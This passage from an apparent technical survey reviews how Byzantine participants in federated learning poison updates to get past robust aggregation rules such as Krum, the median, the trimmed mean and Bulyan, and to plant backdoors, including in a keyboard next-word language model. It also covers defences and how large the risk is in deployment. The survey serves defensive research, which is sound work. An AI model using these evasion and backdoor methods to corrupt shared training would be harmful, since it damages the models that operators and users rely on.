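The limits so far concern error on the honest participants' training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues studied generalisation, which is how well the model does on data it hasn't seen. They measured how much the final model's loss can change when one honest participant replaces a single training example. If replacing one example can change the loss a lot, the model may be fitting accidents of its training data.

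One paper compares attackers who can only falsify their data with Byzantine attackers, who can submit any update. Earlier work had found similar limits on training error for both. For generalisation, the paper proves that if $f$ of the $n$ participants are attackers, falsified data add instability proportional to $f/(n-f)$, while arbitrary updates can add instability proportional to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once at least a third of participants are Byzantine. With seven attackers among 15 participants, these expressions are 0.88 and 2.65.

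The difference arises because Byzantine participants can observe training and change their updates in response. In the proof, they push the model one way until they notice that an honest participant's data have changed, and then push it the other way. Someone who has only falsified a dataset can't change it later, and every update must still be a genuine gradient on those data.

This partly confirms Avent and colleagues' conjecture that update poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning. The result covers only convex losses and one aggregation rule, which searches all groups of $n-f$ updates for the most consistent one and would be far too slow for large runs. Below one third, the evidence is a simulation of a specially constructed problem with 15 participants, in which arbitrary updates did more harm than poisoned data at every number of attackers from one to seven. Boudou and colleagues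 suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to check that each update comes from a dataset the participant committed to in advance. A Byzantine participant could then only falsify data.

### Why a model can meet these bounds and still have a backdoor

The most important limitation of these theorems is that they all concern averages over honest data, which a backdoor may barely change. Suppose a trigger appears in one honest example per million, and the backdoor raises the loss on those examples from 2 to 12. The average loss rises by 0.00001, too little to notice.

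The same is true of the gradient. Let $p$ be the share of honest examples that contain the trigger. The honest gradient is then

$$g=(1-p)\,g_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,g_{\text{trigger}}$$

Suppose the model has finished learning from ordinary examples, so $g_{\text{ordinary}}=0$, while the examples with the trigger produce a gradient of length $100G$. If $p$ is one in a million, the honest gradient has length $0.0001G$. The trimmed mean's long-run limit for 20 participants and two attackers was $0.92G$, so the backdoored model is within it by a factor of more than 9,000. If the trigger never appears in honest data, $p$ is zero and the backdoor doesn't affect the honest gradient. The model would then satisfy even a perfect bound with $\kappa=0$, so a better rule or a sharper proof of the same kind couldn't exclude the backdoor.

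Yin and colleagues limit the distance to the best model, which is a stronger guarantee, but it requires a single best model to exist.

The calculation shows that the theorems don't rule out a backdoored model, but it doesn't show that attackers can steer training to one. The theorems allow some error in each round, which attackers could try to exploit. Suppose honest updates to a weight average zero and typically differ from zero by 0.02. With $\kappa=0.84$, the trimmed mean's output could be off by up to 0.018 in each round. If honest updates don't counteract the change, moving the weight from 0.50 to 0.80, as in the earlier example, would take at least 17 rounds, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

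If no honest participant changes a weight, as with the rare-word embeddings discussed earlier, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median prevent an attacker from changing it. But most weights in a neural network respond to many different inputs, so honest updates to them differ, which gives an attacker some influence over the result.

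## Why can ordinary-looking updates defeat robust aggregation?

Robust aggregation rules ignore updates that lie far from the others, so an attacker can get around them by staying close. In the earlier example with seven participants, the five honest ones submit 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.01. Both attackers now send 0.8 instead of 50, matching one of the honest updates.

| Rule | Both attackers send 50 | Both attackers send 0.8 |
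|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 15.0 | 0.95 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean ($b=2$) | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| Krum | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Krum does worst because three of the seven values are now identical, and identical values are one another's nearest neighbours. Each 0.8 has two neighbours at distance zero and a third whose value is 0.95, which gives it a score of 0.0225. The lowest score among the other values is 0.0425, for 1.1. Krum therefore outputs 0.8 and misses the honest mean by 0.21, more than twice its error when the attackers sent 50. The plain average does as well as the median because it mixes the two false values with five honest ones.

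An error of 0.21 does little harm while the honest updates all raise the weight by about 1, because the model still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. The same error does more harm near a good model, where honest updates average about zero but still differ by chance. Subtracting 1.01 from every value gives honest updates of −0.21, −0.06, −0.01, 0.09 and 0.19, and two attackers at −0.21. Krum now outputs −0.21, the trimmed mean −0.09 and the median −0.06. The weight falls every round even though the honest updates average zero. It stops falling only when it is so far off that the honest updates become positive enough to cancel the attack's effect.

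### Small shifts in every parameter

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, applied this idea to every parameter of a model at once. Their attackers all submitted the same update, which differed from the honest average by a small multiple of the honest spread. They did not need to see anyone else's update, because when all participants draw their data from one distribution, a dozen attackers can estimate the average and the spread from their own data. Similar data remove the error floor that heterogeneity causes, but they also make it easier for attackers to imitate an ordinary update.

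Baruch and colleagues first tested whether such small shifts matter by applying them to all participants under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a full standard deviation cut it to 20.9%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell less, from 96.1% to 82.4% for a full standard deviation.

They then had 20% of the participants shift their CIFAR-10 updates by one standard deviation. The reported accuracy losses must be relative, since Krum's 66% loss is larger than the model's accuracy of 59.6%. The last column converts them.

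| Rule | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant that keeps values near the median) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by trimming) | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Every defence did worse than undefended plain averaging. Plain averaging dilutes the attackers' shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, while Krum can select an attacker's update and pass on the full shift. Even with only 5% attackers, Krum's accuracy fell by a third. Plain averaging is still unsafe, though, because a single oversized update can ruin it.

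The same approach can plant a backdoor. With 12 attackers among 51 participants, a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels worked on 81% of CIFAR-10 images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under plain averaging. Ordinary accuracy fell by four to eight percentage points under the three defences, which an operator training a new model might not notice. The backdoor did poorly under plain averaging partly because the attackers used cautious settings. In a more aggressive test on digits, it worked every time under plain averaging.

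### Pushing the model backwards

Most robustness theorems limit the distance between a rule's output and the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that direction matters more. Training makes progress only if the aggregated gradient points broadly the same way as the true gradient $g$. They therefore require an aggregation rule $F$ to satisfy

$$\langle g,\ \mathbb{E}[F(u_1,\dots,u_n)]\rangle \ge 0$$

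The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is negative when two vectors point in broadly opposite directions. Near a good model, $g$ is short, so an output can be close to $g$ and still point in a broadly opposite direction.

In one example, three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest mean. Krum would reject values as far away as −4 and −2, but it can select a malicious value that is small. In another example, six honest gradients range from 0 to 0.5 with a mean of 0.22, three attackers all send −0.1, and Krum selects −0.1.

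For the median, Xie and colleagues prove that attackers can reverse the expected direction when they are one short of a majority and every entry of the true gradient is smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the least amount by which honest gradients typically vary in each entry. With 25 participants and 12 attackers, the threshold is $0.29\sigma$. Training that goes well eventually brings the gradient below it.

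Their explanation of why earlier experiments missed the problem is convincing. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against very long reversed gradients, which it easily rejects. Yin and colleagues had tested the median against false labels, which probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones that partly cancelled out. In the new tests on CIFAR-10, reversed gradients made the median fail, and short reversed gradients made Krum fail. Each test had 25 participants, with 12 attackers in the median test and 11 in the Krum test. Those shares are close to the most that either rule can tolerate in theory, so the experiments are weak evidence about a run in which 5% of participants are dishonest.

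### A large change in one parameter

Krum compares whole updates by distance, which becomes unreliable when there are millions of parameters. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) showed that an attacker can exploit this to make a large change to a single parameter, and that the possible size of this change grows with the square root of the number of parameters $d$.

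A simplified calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that honest updates differ from their average by about $\sigma$ in each parameter, independently. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, because both contribute errors. Now suppose an attacker submits the honest average itself, except for a change of length $x$. Its squared distance to each honest update is only

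$$d\sigma^2 + x^2$$

As long as $x$ is less than $\sigma\sqrt d$, the attacker's update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum selects it. The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments had about a million parameters, so $\sqrt d$ was about 1,000. If honest values for a parameter typically vary by 0.02, the attacker could change that parameter by almost 20. The experiments confirmed that such an attack can ruin a model trained with Krum or with a rule based on the geometric median.

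The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean catch this attack because they handle each parameter separately, so the altered value stands out. But an attacker allowed to move a distance of $\sigma\sqrt d$ can instead shift each of the million parameters by $\sigma$. No single value then looks unusual, and the result resembles the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

The same geometry explains why Krum made the 2018 backdoor attack stronger. With so many parameters, honest updates surround their average but none lies near it. Late in training, that average is close to zero, so a backdoored model that differs little from the current shared model produces an update near the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated one round with 1,000 participants and found that Krum was very likely to select the attackers' model even when they controlled a tiny fraction of the participants. Krum then outputs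 that model's update whole, so the attackers no longer need to scale it up, and a limit on update length does little to stop them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider Multi-Krum similarly vulnerable. Median-based aggregation protects against model replacement, but it lowered their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

### Attacks designed for a known rule

The attacks described so far work against several rules at once, but attackers who know which rule the server uses can do more damage. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), 20 of the 100 participants were attackers who adapted their updates to the server's rule. The table gives the share of digits that a neural network misclassified after training.

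| Rule | No attack | Attackers send random values | Fitted attack, own updates known | Fitted attack, all updates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Random values caused almost no damage, so a defence tested only against them may look much safer than it is. The damage also depended on the task. On images of tissue from cancer patients, the fitted attack raised the trimmed mean's error from 17% to 69%. Training error kept falling throughout the attacks, so an operator watching for a sudden rise would have seen nothing wrong.

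Keeping the aggregation rule secret helps a little. In tests with a simpler classifier, an attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error at 14% but still raised the median's from 13% to 20%. Taking more local steps between exchanges also made honest models more alike, which left attackers less room to manipulate the result, though with ten steps the attack still increased the error by more than 30%.

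*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) built stronger attacks and tested them on more rules. One of these rules, adaptive federated averaging, discards updates whose direction is unusual compared with the average. The table shows the accuracy that remained when 20% of participants were attackers who knew the rule and every honest update. The best figure in each column is in bold. Only the handwritten character data, which came from 3,400 people, were heterogeneous.

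| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Purchase records | Digits | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 9.9% | 0.8% | 54.7% | 39.3% |
| Multi-Krum | **30.8%** | 70.5% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Bulyan | 21.3% | 62.6% | 87.9% | 45.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 21.9% | 68.6% | 85.2% | **62.4%** |
| Coordinate-wise median | 24.6% | 76.4% | 88.8% | 46.9% |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 19.8% | **88.3%** | **94.0%** | 7.6% |

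Three rules each lead at least one of the four columns. Adaptive federated averaging is the best for purchase records and digits, and the worst for characters. Without an attack, every rule except Krum reached at least 65% on CIFAR-10, so even the best rule there lost more than half of its accuracy under attack.

These attackers knew more than most real ones would. But Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tested attackers who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates, and these attackers still cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by 22 to 41 percentage points, depending on the rule. The lack of knowledge weakened attacks more when the data were heterogeneous and the server used Krum. On the character data, attackers without this knowledge cut Krum's accuracy by 8 points, compared with 30 for those who had it.

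### Bulyan

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* also proposed a remedy, Bulyan, which combines a distance-based rule with one that treats each parameter separately. In its usual form, the server first runs Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to the median. If Krum selects an update with one enormous entry, the second step excludes that entry.

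Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$, so tolerating two attackers takes at least 11 participants, and the example has only seven. Bulyan works only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine, while Krum and the median can both tolerate almost half.

Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, does not stop small shifts. Krum tends to select the attackers' updates, so their share grows before trimming begins. In the test by Baruch and colleagues, 12 of the 51 participants were attackers, and Bulyan's first step kept 27 updates. If those included all 12 malicious ones, the attackers' share rose from 24% to 44%. This is probably why Bulyan lost more accuracy than trimming alone.

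The theory behind Bulyan also depends on a restrictive assumption. Its analysis gives an error that does not grow with the size of the model, but *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* points out that the analysis assumes a fixed limit on the distance between two honest updates, whatever the number of parameters. Krum's analysis lets this distance grow with $\sqrt d$, as in the calculation above. If Bulyan's analysis allows the same growth, its error grows in the same way as Krum's.

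### Failure without an attacker

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, found that several robust rules can fail even when every participant is honest and all draw from the same data. They made a set of handwritten digits in which each class had half as many images as the one before, so the two most common classes made up 75% of the data. They divided the images at random among 16 participants, each of whom computed a gradient from one image at a time.

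Most of the gradients in a typical round came from the two common classes, and they formed a dense group because gradients from images of the same class resemble one another. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum followed that group and treated the rest as outliers. The resulting models learned only two of the ten digits, and their accuracy never exceeded 75%. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

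The problem comes from the shape of the distribution, so adding participants would not solve it. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The median of a million samples would still be very close to 1.26, which is wrong if the goal is the mean. Larger batches help because each participant's gradient then averages over several classes. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore expect median-type rules to be adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, but advise caution with imbalanced data and language tasks, where rare examples matter.

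### Why a rule needs a memory

Karimireddy and colleagues also explain why small shifts are so hard to stop. Most robust rules don't use the record of what each participant sent in earlier rounds, so shuffling the participants' names every round would not change the output. These rules therefore can't distinguish an attacker who pushes the same way every round from an honest participant whose chance errors point in different directions over time.

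They prove that for any such method, with enough participants, there is a simple training problem on which the final loss stays above the minimum by at least an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the attackers' share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ is the curvature of the error surface. The role of the curvature is easy to see with one weight. If the surface is a bowl, honest gradients pull the weight back with a force of $\mu$ times its distance from the bottom. A steady push of $b$ therefore holds it at a distance of $b/\mu$, where the loss is $b^2/2\mu$ above the minimum. Krum's push of 0.21 in the opening example costs 0.022 when $\mu=1$, and ten times as much in a bowl with a tenth of the curvature.

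Participants can supply the missing memory themselves. Instead of its latest gradient $g_{i,t}$, each participant sends a running average,

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

which is a form of momentum. It differs from the outer momentum in DiLoCo, which blends updates only after the server has averaged them. With $\beta = 0.9$, each submission mainly reflects the last ten or so gradients. If chance errors are independent, their typical size falls to about 23% of what it was, but a steady push does not shrink at all. In the opening example, the honest spread would fall from 0.136 to about 0.03, and an attacker at −0.21 would stand out clearly. To blend in as before, the attackers would have to reduce their shift to about 0.05. Any suitable robust rule can then do the aggregation, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error from a fixed group of attackers shrinks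 toward zero as training continues.

The remedy averages out only chance differences, so if participants' data differ permanently, attackers can still pass off their updates as normal variation. It also requires the same participants to return round after round, because a phone that the server picks only once has no history to average. If a different group of participants could be Byzantine each round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory.

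*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) still uses momentum, applying it twice, and proves convergence when all participants compress what they send and fewer than half are Byzantine. In its bound, the contribution of gradient noise, including the part attackers can exploit, halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues paired momentum with a new aggregation rule. Ordinary norm clipping measures an update's length from zero. Centred clipping measures it from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate, and shortens only the difference:

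$$v \leftarrow v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|u_i-v\|}\right)$$

In the example with seven participants, let $v = 1.0$ and the limit $\tau = 0.2$. If both attackers send 50, each can add only 0.2 to the sum, and the result is 1.06. If both send 0.8, no update is more than 0.2 from $v$, so nothing is clipped and the result is 0.95, the same as the plain average. Centred clipping alone therefore does little to stop shifts inside the honest spread. Momentum narrows that spread, which allows a tighter limit.

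The server does not have to compare every pair of updates, so the rule needs much less computation than Krum for large groups. One pass was usually enough in the experiments. Karimireddy and colleagues also say the rule is compatible with secure aggregation, though a server that can't see the updates would need some way to check that participants had clipped them.

Centred clipping and other robust rules were tested on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants. Without momentum, all of them lost a lot of accuracy to the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Momentum generally improved every rule. With it, centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers, both against five attackers using that attack and against 11 using the reversed gradients of *Fall of Empires*.

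The proof gives much less assurance than the experiments. It covers attacks by at most 10% of participants. At 10%, it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these constants.

### Does any rule lead throughout?

New defences usually do well in the papers that introduce them, but later attacks reveal weaknesses. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer, finds the direction in which updates differ most and removes those that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR-10, attacks reduced accuracy by at most 6.1 percentage points under this defence, compared with 36.8 under the best of the older rules. With heterogeneous data, it clearly outperformed those rules only against attackers who couldn't see the honest updates. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated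 Learning* (2024) proposed another defence and an attack, Trapsetter, that did more damage than earlier attacks. It also warned against regarding existing defences as secure.

Tripathi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. They tested SpectralKrum and eight other robust methods against seven attacks, in more than 56,000 rounds of training on very unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images. SpectralKrum uses past aggregates to learn the directions in which the model normally moves. It applies Krum to those directions only, then discards updates that move too far in other directions. It was competitive against reversed updates and against attackers who tried to imitate normal directions. It had no consistent advantage over simpler rules against false labels and shifts within the honest range, and the researchers do not claim that it is best overall.

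One of the attacks gradually distorts the record of past aggregates until malicious directions look normal. SpectralKrum held up reasonably well, but the attack shows that a defence that relies on past aggregates also gives attackers a new target.

Krum's results against backdoors are also mixed. In the small jet-engine study by Mitra and colleagues in 2026, it blocked a backdoor far better than the median did. But it was the easiest rule to exploit in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and in those of Baruch and colleagues.

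No rule did best in all of these comparisons. Against untargeted attacks, the evidence counts against using Krum alone, which came last in most of the tests described here. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median look like safer defaults, because they avoided the near-total collapses that some other rules had in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests. The trimmed mean also keeps more of what participants with rare data contribute, provided the operator can put a reasonable upper limit on the number of attackers.

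## How large is the risk in federated learning as companies run it?

In most of the experiments that broke robust aggregation rules, attackers made up a fifth or more of the participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody could plausibly control that much of a large network of phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its participants would be 250 million phones.

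"Back to the Drawing Board" estimates that an attacker could tamper with the updates of at most 0.01% of devices, or with the data on at most 0.1%. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of deployed systems but also an interest in the conclusion.

Their argument is mainly about cost. At their estimate of about $25 for a cheap phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and a quarter of them would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to break the phones' security, avoid malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might compromise 10% or more of the phones, but would probably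 control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

### How many attackers a round contains

If 0.1% of devices are compromised, a round of 100 contains 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 attackers on average. The chance that a round contains at least one is $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. Three or more would appear together only about once in 6,700 rounds, so a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end would almost always drop at least as many from each end as there are attackers. If 10% of devices were compromised, a round would contain ten attackers on average.

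The results are different for larger rounds, such as the one with 6,500 participants in the last row of the table. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) uses that round size in an analysis of Gboard's English language model. Each cell gives the expected number of attackers, then the chance of at least one.

| Participants in the round | 0.01% compromised | 0.1% compromised |
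|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 / 0.5% | 0.05 / 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.01 / 1.0% | 0.1 / 9.5% |
| 6,500 | 0.65 / 48% | 6.5 / 99.9% |

### What so few attackers can do to accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted poisoning on three tasks with heterogeneous data. The handwritten character task had 34,000 participants, with 50 taking part in each round. The CIFAR-10 task had 1,000 participants and the purchase records task had 5,000, both with 25 taking part in each round. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging.

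| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Update poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The figures for characters are uncertain because another passage in the paper gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for update poisoning. The figure of 0.01% of 1,000 participants is also odd, because it equals a tenth of a participant.

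They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in phone networks, and that earlier researchers were wrong to say a single attacker could prevent convergence. This seems too strong, because a loss of nine or ten points is large, and they themselves say that a fall from 85% to around 80% would matter to a company.

They also measured the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, which leaves out any damage after the peak. They acknowledge that under plain averaging, the first attacker the server picks can stop all further learning. With 50 participants per round and 0.01% attackers, the server takes about 200 rounds on average to pick one, and the model may already be good by then. With 6,500 participants per round, it would take about two rounds.

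The evidence for simple defences is much better. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks at these shares of attackers reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point on any task. Even with 1% attackers, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and clipping lost less than five points. Clipping needs about as little computation as averaging, so Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether a large service needs anything more elaborate. Against data poisoning, capping the number of examples each participant can use was highly effective by itself.

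Clipping also removes the problem with large rounds. A round of 6,500 clients is more likely to include an attacker, but one attacker can move the average by at most 1/6,500 of the length limit.

### Reasons to expect more risk

These experiments did not cover backdoors, which a single scaled-up update can plant under plain averaging. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) confirmed this on a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 model. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and each round has 100 participants, an undefended model would almost certainly be exposed to an attacker within 1,000 rounds, since the chance that the server picks none is only about 1 in 22,000.

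Limiting the length of updates stopped the one-round attack but not an attacker who took part in every round and used rare inputs. That attacker's backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. However, the attacker made up about 3% of the participants in each round. Lycklama and colleagues think an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all devices to maintain that presence, which means hundreds of thousands of devices in a large network.

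An attacker who controlled 0.1% of devices would, in rounds of 100 devices, take part about as often as the attacker in *Attack of the Tails*, whose edge-case backdoors got past clipping. But rounds in that paper's plane experiment had only 10 devices, so the attacker's updates had ten times the weight. It is unclear whether an attack with a tenth of that weight would also succeed over thousands of rounds.

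The two groups disagree about which threat matters more. Lycklama and colleagues expect operators to notice untargeted poisoning eventually, because accuracy stops improving. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect a small drop in accuracy to go unnoticed, because the company has no benchmark for how good its model could have been. The second view is more convincing for attacks that lower accuracy by only a few points.

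The estimate of 0.01% could also be too low. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that an attacker could take over a popular app, or a software component that many apps share, instead of buying phones one at a time. They also assume that the company can keep out fake participants, which cost much less than phones. This may be optimistic, since Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, according to a news report they cite. Their case rests on costs and simulations rather than recorded attacks on deployed systems, so the true share remains a guess.

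Studies of attacks and defences assume different shares of malicious participants. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake participant for every five genuine ones, and Wehbi and colleagues illustrate their 2026 defence with ten poisoned participants out of 30. Results at these levels are useful as stress tests but are poor estimates of the risk to a keyboard model.

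### Hospitals and banks

Some federated systems have a few large members instead of millions of phones. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one compromised member makes up 10% of the participants in every round, so the experiments with many attackers are relevant here.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated consortia in which some of the members' customers supplied false data. The effect was negligible even under plain averaging, whether the false data were spread across all members or concentrated in a few. They did not test members who submit false updates, because they consider this impractical. An outsider would have to stay hidden inside a professionally maintained system for a long time, and a dishonest member would risk a lawsuit or prosecution.

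That is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but relying on deterrence alone leaves the model unprotected if it fails. A small consortium can use defences that need more computation. With ten members, Krum compares only 45 pairs of updates. Open language-model runs can also have a few large contributors, but those contributors aren't bound by contracts.

### Why the server can't simply inspect the updates

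A keyboard company has good reason not to look at individual updates, because they can reveal what a user typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the privacy of Gboard's next-word model. They recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed, and also recovered their order. Training on small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the median and Krum need them. Suppose ten hidden updates to one parameter add up to −500. They could be ten honest updates of −50, or nine of +1 and one of −509. The plain average is −50 in both cases, while the median is −50 in the first and +1 in the second. The server also can't clip updates it can't see, so clipping would have to happen on the phones, where an attacker can skip it.

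An earlier system, BREA, runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. In a comparison by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) with 250 participants, BREA took 18.5 times as long as their own system, *EIFFeL*. Checks on one update at a time, such as a length limit, are easier to combine with secrecy.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

In RoFL, each participant sends a commitment to every parameter of its update. A commitment hides a number but prevents the sender from changing it later. For a parameter $w$ and a secret random mask $r$, its main part is

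$$C = g^{w}h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying everyone's commitments gives $g^{\sum w}h^{\sum r}$. Secure aggregation tells the server the sum of the masks, so it can remove the second factor and is left with $g^{\sum w}$. Finding an exponent in such a group is normally infeasible, but here it is quick because the sum is a fairly small whole number.

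The participant also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within the limit. It commits to the square of each parameter, proves that these are the correct squares, and proves that they add up to less than the limit squared. It must also prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps round. If it wrapped at 100, as in the earlier example of secure aggregation, a parameter of 10 would have a square of 0, and a long update could pass as a short one.

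The proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer. For an update with 262,000 parameters, creating them took 157 seconds on a powerful machine and 514 on a weaker one. Each participant had to send 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. The upload grows in proportion to the model's size, so the 10-million-parameter word predictor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues would require almost 3 GB from each phone in every round. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each participant. Checking 6,500 participants would take one such machine about 35 hours per round, though many machines could share the work.

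A faster version limits each parameter separately and checks only a random sample, which the server chooses after the participants have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of an update's parameters are over the limit, the chance of missing all of them is at most one in 100 million. An attack that changes fewer parameters could escape detection. The table gives total training times with 48 participants. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the length-proof times for the last two models.

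| Model | Secure aggregation only | With length proofs | With sampled parameter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 19,000 parameters | 6 min | 349 min | 53 min |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 parameters | 57 min | 5,999 min | 348 min |
| Shakespeare text, 818,000 parameters | 294 min | 1,874 min | 371 min |

The text model has the smallest relative slowdown because its ordinary training already takes so long.

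EIFFeL has the participants check one another. Each one splits its update into shares. In a simple version of the method, a participant hides the number 7 by picking a random slope, say 4, and giving three others the values 11, 15 and 19, the heights of the line $7+4x$ at $x=1$, 2 and 3. One share reveals nothing, but any two determine the line and therefore the 7. If someone else hides a 1 with the line $1+2x$, the shares are 3, 5 and 7. Adding the two sets of shares gives 14, 20 and 26, which lie on the line $8+6x$, so the server can recover the total of 8 without learning either number.

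EIFFeL uses more complicated curves, so that a larger group of attackers can pool their shares and still learn nothing. Each participant also splits up a proof that its update passes a public test. The other participants check their shares of the proof and add up only the updates that pass. Error correction fixes false shares as long as fewer than about a third of participants are malicious. The test can be, for example, a limit on the update's length or a comparison with an update that the server computed on public data.

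With 100 participants, a round took 2.4 seconds for 1,000 parameters, and each participant had to transfer 132 MB for 10,000 parameters. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed a CIFAR-10 model from 273,000 parameters to that size, which lowered its accuracy by about 7%. The data per participant grow with the square of the number of participants, so a round of 6,500 would require each phone to transfer more than 500 GB. This version is therefore suitable only for much smaller groups, though they suggest a way to make the growth much slower.

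They also claim to handle bad updates better than RoFL. They say RoFL has to abandon a round when one update fails its check, because the masks cancel only if everyone's update is included, so an attacker could stall training indefinitely. But Lycklama and colleagues say that the server discards the bad update and flags the sender. This may be possible because the underlying protocol can reconstruct the masks of participants who drop out.

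*Armadillo* (2025) builds length limits into another secure aggregation protocol. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), participants commit separately to an update scaled to a standard length and to its original length.

### What Google's keyboard does

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that federated applications used only plain averaging to combine updates. Google has since made clipping and noise standard for Gboard's language models, as part of differential privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google had trained and deployed more than twenty models this way, that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had privacy guarantees, and that every future launch of a neural language model would require them. The clipping limit can adapt during training.

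Google presents these measures as privacy protections, but they include the same simple defence that worked well against rare attackers. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation. Without it, the server could enforce the limit on update size itself, so the other models did not need RoFL's computationally intensive proofs.

The privacy guarantee offers little protection against a botnet. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* gives a privacy budget of 0.641 for the production English model, on a scale where smaller is more private. On this scale, a group's budget grows with the square of its size, so the budget for ten phones is about 64.

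Google is now testing a different approach based on trusted execution environments. These are isolated areas of a processor that can prove which program is running and hide its data from the machine's owner. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, had expected them to play a larger role. In the 2026 test on some of Gboard's users, a model trained with this system needed a third of the privacy budget, and typing speed did not fall. Training took three weeks, instead of the two months needed for the previous production model.

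These results concern privacy and speed, not poisoning. In principle, a program inside such an environment could compare individual updates using a median or Krum and release only the result, without proofs on encrypted numbers. Users would have to trust the hardware instead. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that the privacy of a related system depends on processors from AMD, Intel and others working correctly.

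## What changes when strangers train a large language model together?

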